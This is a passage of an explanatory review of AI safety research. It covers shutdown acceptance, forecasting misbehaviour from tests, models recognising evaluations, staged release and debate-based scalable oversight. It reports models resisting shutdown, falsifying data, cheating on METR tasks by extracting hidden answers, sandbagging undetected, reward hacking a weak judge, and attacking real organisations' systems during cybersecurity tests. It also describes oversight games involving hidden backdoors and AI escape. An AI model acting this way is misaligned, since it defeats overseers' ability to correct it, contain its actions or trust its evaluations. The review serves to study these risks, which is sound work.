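If the AI system asks first, the overseer can stop a mistake instead of discovering it later. But the file example shows that asking achieves little if the question leaves out what she needs to know. If the AI told her whether the code was legacy or modern, she could make the right decision every time. Always asking would then be worth 2, more than the 1.75 the AI achieves by sometimes acting alone.

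She would also need to be able to trust the message. An AI system trained to win approval might learn to describe its plans in whatever way gets them approved, which would be deceptive inflation again. Even a system that shares her goal may do better by telling her less. Garber and colleagues show that this can happen when she doesn't consider what the AI's decision to ask reveals about the situation.

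Each request also takes up her time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) therefore studies when people with little capacity for oversight should use it. Unlike the off-switch game, it doesn't require the AI to be unsure about what people want.

Other researchers have looked for ways to make AI systems accept shutdown without relying on this uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by Thornley for an AI that has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, and so has no reason to resist being switched off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of goals that guarantees an AI accepts correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Such a proof covers only systems that have those goals, and developers would still have to train a system to have them.

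*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not always accept shutdown in an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. Developers therefore can't assume that the models they already have will defer to them. The result doesn't refute the off-switch game, because nobody has shown that these models meet its assumptions.

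## Predicting an AI system's behaviour from tests and records

Developers who can't count on a model to accept correction need to know how it will behave before many people use it. They mostly find out by testing it and reading records of what it has done. This evidence covers only some of the situations the model will meet, so they have to infer how it will behave in the rest.

### What a clean record shows

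Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. Statisticians call this value of p the 95 per cent upper bound. The developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher, but a rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. If a model passes all of n tests, the bound is roughly 3/n, so it would have to pass about 3 million tests without a failure to show that failures are rarer than one in a million.

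Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day. To learn more from each prompt, they estimate the probability that it will produce a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if every answer so far was harmless. The highest probability in a set of prompts tends to rise predictably as the set grows. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 10^6 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10^3. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about 3 per cent of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 18 per cent.

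When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for spotting problems early, though a factor of ten is a wide margin for a serious harm.

Both calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, and the 3/n rule also assumes that they are independent. If a developer writes 100 variations on each of ten scenarios, the 1,000 results may reveal little more about an eleventh scenario than ten results would.

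### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more like actual use by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then used an automatic grader to detect misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates in actual use.

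Their forecasts for three models were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, the replays were right 92 per cent of the time and OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right 54 per cent of the time. But the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it.

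The worst forecast was for a form of cheating the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how the model's tools responded. Without these differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

Replaying conversations can also miss rare problems that nobody expected. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003 per cent. Misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies.

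### When two explanations fit the same behaviour

Even unlimited records from one setting may not settle what an AI system will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer, on three assumptions:

- The system acts as if it has an internal model of what causes what.
- It chooses whatever that model predicts will best achieve a goal the observer knows.
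- In the setting where people have watched it, its predictions about the effects of each action are correct. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the records, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure, and among them A always works and B works half the time. Among the other 60 per cent, each treatment works a third of the time.

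Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which gives all of them the blood pressure that only 40 per cent had before. The table shows two internal models the AI might have, both of which fit the records exactly.

| Success rate | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In the records | 60% | 40% |
| With the second drug, according to one model | 80% | 20% |
| With the second drug, according to the other | 40% | 80% |

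The AI would choose A with one of these models and B with the other, and nobody can tell from the records which model it has. The records don't show how often the AI expects each treatment to work in the 60 per cent of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. It might expect A to work in anywhere from none to all of them, so its estimate for A could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. For B, the range is 20 to 80 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

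The observer can rule out B only if the lowest possible estimate for A is above the highest possible estimate for B. Suppose a share *a* of the recorded cases already met the new condition, and the treatments' success rates in those cases were s_A and s_B. If the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the requirement is

s_A − s_B > (1 − a)/a.

When *a* is 0.4, the gap in success rates would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible. If 80 per cent of patients had already had that blood pressure, any gap above 0.25 would rule out B, and the actual gap is 0.5. If half the cases or fewer meet the condition, no gap is large enough.

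Observers can narrow the range of behaviour they expect from an AI by watching it in more settings. If the AI learns that part of its environment has changed, and nobody knows how it has changed, they cannot rule out any behaviour. The range also widens if the AI's goal differs slightly from the one they assume. If they know nothing about how the two goals are related, the AI's behaviour in the old setting does not constrain its behaviour in the new one at all.

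These are worst-case limits, much as Rice's theorem is for programs in general. They allow for every internal model that fits the records, but real systems may tend to have simple ones. Developers can also test what the AI chooses for simulated patients who take the second drug. This kind of test works for any condition they think of and can reproduce.

People may be unable to reproduce the conditions of real use in a test. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, and people have watched it only in tests, then *a* is zero and its past behaviour doesn't rule out any behaviour in real use.

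### Models that recognise tests

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test records and 333 records of real use, and asked questions to find out which records each model took to be tests. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a test record as more test-like than a record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest within that family.

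Some of the clues have nothing to do with testing. All the models Li and colleagues compared tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so the scores depend partly on which model wrote the records. The experiment also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and they may not consider the question on their own.

Many AI systems now recognise when they are being tested, judging by the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent when it reasoned for longest, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But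 Apollo did not regard such low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

Whether a model recognises a test matters only if recognition changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI. Adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models gave much less biased answers when researchers began each prompt with a note that it was a test. When Anthropic suppressed an internal signal of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to a passage from the company's report quoted in a forum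 thread started by Ivanov.

By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. These findings may be compatible, because editing a model's written reasoning may leave its internal signals unchanged. Other researchers found that the size and direction of the effect depend on the model. A model might even behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions there have no real consequences.

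Developers have sometimes discarded results from tests that the model appeared to detect. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, which used many variations on three extreme scenarios. The model's output often mentioned that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in these tests to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

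Replaying real work makes it less likely that a model will recognise a test, but some models still do. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the replays, and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. The figure for the original work, which several models had done, was 0.76 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the finding that Astra misbehaves less, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

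### Scoring a model that cheats

The choice of what counts as success in a test can also change the result enormously. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer.

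| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

When a model cheats on a task, it is unclear whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability and counting it as a success may overestimate it. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

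### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 it emerged that some tests were less isolated than the people running them thought. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies' computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests, both believed this, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Three models gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

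The models' written reasoning shows how each one interpreted the signs that its targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it carried on. In two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Its actions affected 15 real systems.
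- An unreleased research model treated its targets as simulated for most of the run. When it found that one had no connection with the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. The models mistook real systems for part of a test, and did things that would have been acceptable only if those systems had been part of it. Researchers usually worry instead that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would outside one.

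The incidents also show how easily a small sample can miss a problem. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. If they had been scattered at random, someone who checked 1,000 runs would have had about a 96 per cent chance of seeing none. But four of the six came from a single scenario, so a check that left out that scenario would have missed most of them.

Small changes in instructions can also have a large effect on behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often noted in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, but the institute does not yet know how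 much this affected its behaviour.

### Reading a model's internal workings

The obvious response to the medical example is to find out which internal model the AI has. Interpretability researchers try to do this by studying the numbers a neural network computes. They aim to learn how the system represents its situation and what it expects its actions to do, which watching its behaviour does not settle.

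Researchers have had some success in detecting signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and in changing how a model behaves during tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test, without saying so, in about 29 per cent of the records from one set of tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add certain notes to computer code only during tests. When they shifted its internal activity towards the pattern associated with real use, it added fewer notes.

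In that experiment the researchers knew what the model would do in real use because they had trained that behaviour into it. With an ordinary model they can't be sure that they have found every signal that matters, or that adjusting one leaves everything else unchanged. They also can't use interpretability to learn which situations the model will meet after release.

### Releasing a model in stages

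A staged release gives a model to a small group first, so developers can learn about real use while fewer people are exposed to any failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that, at the US government's request, the company started with a preview for a few trusted partners. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI started with a limited set of organisations and planned to include all paying ChatGPT users within days.

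Early use can supply far more evidence than tests. If early users sent 3 million requests and nothing went wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in a million. But this holds only if someone would notice a failure, and if later users resemble the early ones. Trusted partners are unlikely to try to misuse a model, so their use provides little evidence about misuse. A few days may also be too short for some harms to appear, such as a software fault that causes trouble months later.

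### Outside evaluators and safety cases

Outside evaluators help with a different problem, which is that the developer knows things the public doesn't. They may also think of tests that the developer's staff missed. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's full written reasoning, OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire and a version of the model without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company.

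As conditions of this access, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation as formal oversight. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour. If a later model seemed better behaved, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection, and it thinks an ordinary evaluation before release could not determine whether it had.

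Evaluators embedded in the company would have a better chance, because they could examine training records, monitoring systems and incidents as they happened. But they might still be able to check only a fraction of what the company's AI systems do, and the public would benefit only if the evaluators were free to publish their findings.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It helps people work out what follows from the evidence they have and what they are assuming, but it adds no new observations. Suppose a developer claims that a model will cause serious harm in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, and has run 30,000 tests without a failure. The claim also depends on the tests being independent and similar to real use, on the model behaving the same way when it recognises a test, and on the graders noticing every serious failure. If any of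 these assumptions is wrong, running more tests would not make up for it.

Writing assumptions down also gives people a reason to check them. A safety case for Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises would have included the claim that the machines had no internet access. Anthropic says checking this carefully before the tests began could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases across the industry, so models' ability to recognise tests weakens many of these cases. A developer could instead argue that a model couldn't cause a certain harm even if it tried. That argument fails if the model can deliberately do badly in tests of its ability, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to. A developer could also rely on safeguards outside the model, such as monitors that block dangerous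 actions. The case would then depend less on predicting the model's behaviour and more on showing that the safeguards work even when the model tries to get around them.

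## Judging work that is beyond the judge's own ability

Tests, monitors and safety cases rely on someone recognising a failure. The programmer in the earlier example could read all forty files and two hundred commands and still be unable to tell whether the repair was right. Unlike an overseer with partial observability, she would have the information but lack the skill to evaluate it. A patient can look at her X-ray and not know whether the bone is broken. More X-rays would not help her, but a radiologist who pointed to the crack might.

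Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising an AI system that is more capable than its judge. Most use other AI systems to show the judge where to look.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

A weaker judge can sometimes catch a stronger system's mistakes because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Suppose an AI system multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the result as C. The usual method takes a billion multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker way to check the result. The judge picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by that column, and then multiplies A by the result. The judge also multiplies C by the original column and compares the two final columns. If C is correct, they match. If C is wrong, they differ at least half the time. Each check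 takes about 3 million multiplications, and a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks, each with a new random column.

Other answers are about as hard to check as to find. If an AI system proposes a delivery route through 30 towns, anyone can add up the distances and confirm that it is under 900 kilometres. But confirming that no shorter route exists is, as far as anyone knows, generally about as hard as solving the problem from scratch. The difficulty of checking an answer therefore depends on what is claimed about it. A programmer can easily confirm that a program fails on an input she is shown, but confirming that it never fails may be impossible in practice.

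Language models seem to be better at checking than at solving. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems and correctly judged 76 to 91 per cent of proposed solutions. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because a model that solves 65 per cent of problems would be right 65 per cent of the time by approving all its own solutions.

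### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how far a judge's ability can fall behind before oversight fails. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI system that tries to defeat it, and rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, then

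P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side an even chance. A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, so the weaker player wins about 9 per cent of the time.

Each model also has a general rating, based on how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. Engels and colleagues expected a model's rating in a particular game to stay flat until the model can play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, then level off once the model plays perfectly. They tested this with a game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win on the next turn, and by the same reasoning the earlier numbers to aim for are 11, 6 and 1. The weakest models did badly, while the strongest found this strategy, and greater ability beyond that point made no difference.

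An overseer that cannot supervise a much stronger system directly might use nested oversight, in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's game rating. Against a system 400 points more capable, the overseer has a 50 per cent chance. Adding one intermediate system halfway between them creates two stages, each with a 76 per cent chance, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four stages, the overall chance falls to 52 per cent. If the overseer starts with no advantage, adding a second stage reduces its chance from 9 per cent to 6.

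Engels and colleagues estimated success rates for four games when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the player secretly working against it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
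| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would score 50 per cent in debate, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games, so debate may not be as much safer than the others as it looks. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better at debate on three of the four sets of questions, while more capable debaters were not much better at fooling them. On the fourth set, the ability of judges and debaters made little difference.

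Games like these can show which tasks favour the overseer and whether that advantage grows or shrinks as both sides improve, but not how likely people are to lose control of a real system. The researchers told the models to deceive, the hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and in Wargames another language model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped. Describing a clever escape is much easier than carrying one out. The nested calculation also assumes that the stages are independent and that a system that loses one game can be trusted to supervise the next.

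### The theory of debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a less capable judge, and training rewards whichever system the judge believes. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honest debaters would usually win.

A dispute over a large sum shows how this could work. Suppose one debater claims to know the total of 1,024 receipts, the other says the total is wrong, and the judge has no time to add them up. The second debater asks for a subtotal for each half of the pile. If the subtotals don't add up to the claimed total, the judge can see the mistake. If they do add up but the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must also be wrong, and the second debater picks that half and asks for its two subtotals. After at most ten rounds, they are disputing the amount on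 one receipt, which the judge can read.

Debate needs a task that splits into parts, a judge who can check the smallest part, and an honest debater who knows which part is wrong. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with experiments in which debaters helped a limited judge classify images by revealing information. They acknowledged that they did not yet know whether people would be good enough judges of real debates. Most later experiments used a simpler format, in which the judge reads a few short speeches and picks a side.

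### Why hidden information changes the results

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In many studies, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

Debate has done best when the debaters can see something the judge can't. In one common test, the judge answers questions about a story that only the debaters have read. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged more accurately after debates than after consultancies, and Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges. The honest debater can show the judge the passage that settles the question, and the judge may need only ordinary reading skills to see that it does.

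When the judge can read the story too, she may find the relevant passage without help. Any further benefit from debate has to come from helping her understand what she has read. Debate has had weaker results in experiments where no information is hidden from the judge. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that in such experiments, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer on her own.

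If debate succeeds when passages are hidden from the judge, that is evidence that it can fill gaps in the judge's information. It is weaker evidence that debate can help a judge evaluate work beyond their ability, which is the harder problem for oversight.

### AI judges that can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case. One AI system proposed a solution, and a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with consultancy, in which the first system defended its own solution without a critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

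The table gives gains in percentage points of F1, the measure used in the Dutch birth contest, averaged over right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
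| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges, mostly by stopping them from approving wrong solutions. The gains for the last two were too small to distinguish from zero. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. Because both conditions failed together, we can't tell from five pairings which one mattered more.

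Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism may be enough to judge one answer.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that debaters should cooperate rather than compete. In their method, two AI consultants who disagree look for the specific point that causes their disagreement, and either may change its answer. The judge then reads the discussion. The researchers tested this on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two consultants had answered correctly. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

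The judges got 19.6 per cent of the questions right on average on their own. After a debate they got 49.2 per cent right, which is no better than guessing between the two answers. With cooperation they got 62.1 per cent right, and they got 57.0 per cent right after reading the two consultants' separate arguments, with no discussion between them.

However, the better consultant in each pair was right 64.6 per cent of the time before any discussion. Someone who knew from earlier tests which consultant was better could have done slightly better by accepting its first answer. The consultants also reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge accepted what they agreed on all but twice. The judge therefore contributed little to the score, which mostly measures how well two AI systems settle their differences. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are generally honest.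 If both argued for the same falsehood, their agreement would not protect the judge.

### Debate during training

Judging answers is harder during training than after it, because a model in training can learn what fools its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read each solution, and the model received a reward if the judge rated the final answer correct. In debate training, the judge also read a criticism of the solution, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but never showed them to the judge.

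Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained a model using the correct answers.

The slower decline matters more than the improvement of two percentage points, because developers use AI judges mainly where they have no correct answers. Without those answers, they can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

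This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

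### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI judges on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One claim was that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. In all, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

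In the main debate group, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The table compares the debate group with AI judges that the researchers had given no particular beliefs.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
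| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The paper's title is accurate about improvement, but most of the AI judges were far more accurate than the people both before and after the debate. These judges probably knew many of the facts from training and had little to learn. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. This fits the earlier results with hidden passages. Nobody hid anything here, but the debaters knew about supersonic aircraft and most of the people did not.

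The result for people is encouraging but less certain than it seems. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had 92 people, so the true rate behind the final 57.6 per cent could plausibly be from about 47 to 68 per cent. Even if the debate had only made people doubt their first answers and guess, their accuracy would have risen from 41 per cent towards 50.

Combining several people's votes improved accuracy. Groups that voted after reading the debate were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

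### When a falsehood is more persuasive

The most obvious objection to debate is that judges may reward the better speaker. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this using detective stories with known solutions. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, and each of 369 people read one debate and chose which suspect they thought was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches with rhetorical techniques meant to exploit common biases in judgement, sometimes the side that accused the real culprit and sometimes the side that accused an innocent suspect.

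On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 per cent range 2.9 to 14.2). The evidence in the stories was the same, so presentation alone can decide some debates. If only the dishonest debater used these techniques, a judge's accuracy might fall from 70 per cent to about 61 per cent.

The techniques worked for either side, so the experiment doesn't show that falsehoods have an advantage. It may also overstate the effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. They also left the other side's speeches as they were, so the opponent couldn't point out the trick. Debate is supposed to protect the judge through such replies, and a fuller test would allow them.

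Carro and colleagues found a related problem in panels of AI judges that discussed a debate before deciding. They gave some judges true beliefs and others false ones. In panels made of seven copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with correct minorities giving up their answer 11.1 per cent of the time and incorrect minorities switching to the right one 27.8 per cent of the time. A panel of identical judges may therefore add little protection against a persuasive falsehood, because a mistake that convinces one judge is likely to convince the others.

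### When the honest argument is too long

An honest debater may also lose because the truth takes too long to explain. Short speeches are easier to follow, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their word limit could stop a critic from making a point clearly enough. One answer is to split the argument into small parts, as in the receipts example, so that the judge has to follow only the part in dispute.

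This answer fails if nobody can find the part that is wrong, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the second debater is sure that the total is wrong, perhaps because it exceeds what the family earned, but can't add up the receipts either. In each round, the debater has to guess which half contains the mistake. If only one receipt is wrong, the chance of reaching it after ten guesses is one in 1,024. The judge will almost certainly see a correct receipt and conclude that the total was right. A dishonest debater could create this situation by building a long argument with an error that is hard to find.

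Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed a form of debate designed to reduce this risk. Their result is theoretical, and the 2026 experiments did not test it. Elasky and colleagues think the problem doesn't directly apply to their short format, but it could matter for the long research projects that people may eventually want AI systems to do.

### Accepting only what passes a check

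A different approach is to judge an AI system's answer only by the checks it passes, however convincing the system is. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this idea from computer science, where an interactive proof lets a weak verifier question a powerful prover that may be lying. The person can ask the AI system for any explanation, but only a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim counts as evidence.

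In the main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the organiser finds that a speaker has to be in two rooms at 10:15, that one failed check is enough to reject the claim, whatever anyone argues. Accepting the claim takes many successful checks, because there might be a conflict somewhere the organiser hasn't looked.

Suppose a check exposes a false claim with probability d when the person does it properly, and she does it properly with probability c. If she accepts only after k successful checks, then

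P(accepts a false claim) ≤ (1 − cd)^k.

If the AI system always supplies the information she needs, then

P(accepts a true claim) ≥ c^k.

More checks make her less likely to accept a false claim, but they give her more chances to reject a true one by mistake. In the matrix example, d is one half. If she does 99 per cent of checks properly, five checks keep the risk of accepting a wrong answer to about 3 per cent, and she will accept a correct one at least 95 per cent of the time. If she does only 90 per cent properly, she needs six checks to keep the risk below 5 per cent, and the formula guarantees only that she will accept a correct answer at least 53 per cent of the time.

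Random checking saves work only when most errors are easy to find with a random check. If a schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks just one, a random check finds the problem 1 per cent of the time. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake in checking would need 299 random checks to reduce the risk of missing the problem to 5 per cent, whereas she could be certain after checking all 100 requirements once.

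Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about very hard exam questions. The questioner rejected most of the wrong answers the other model had been told to defend. But when the models answered normally, the answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how often a person would do such checks correctly. For many questions, such as whether a research plan is promising, nobody has yet found a check with a known chance of exposing a wrong answer.

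## Checking more AI activity than people can attend to

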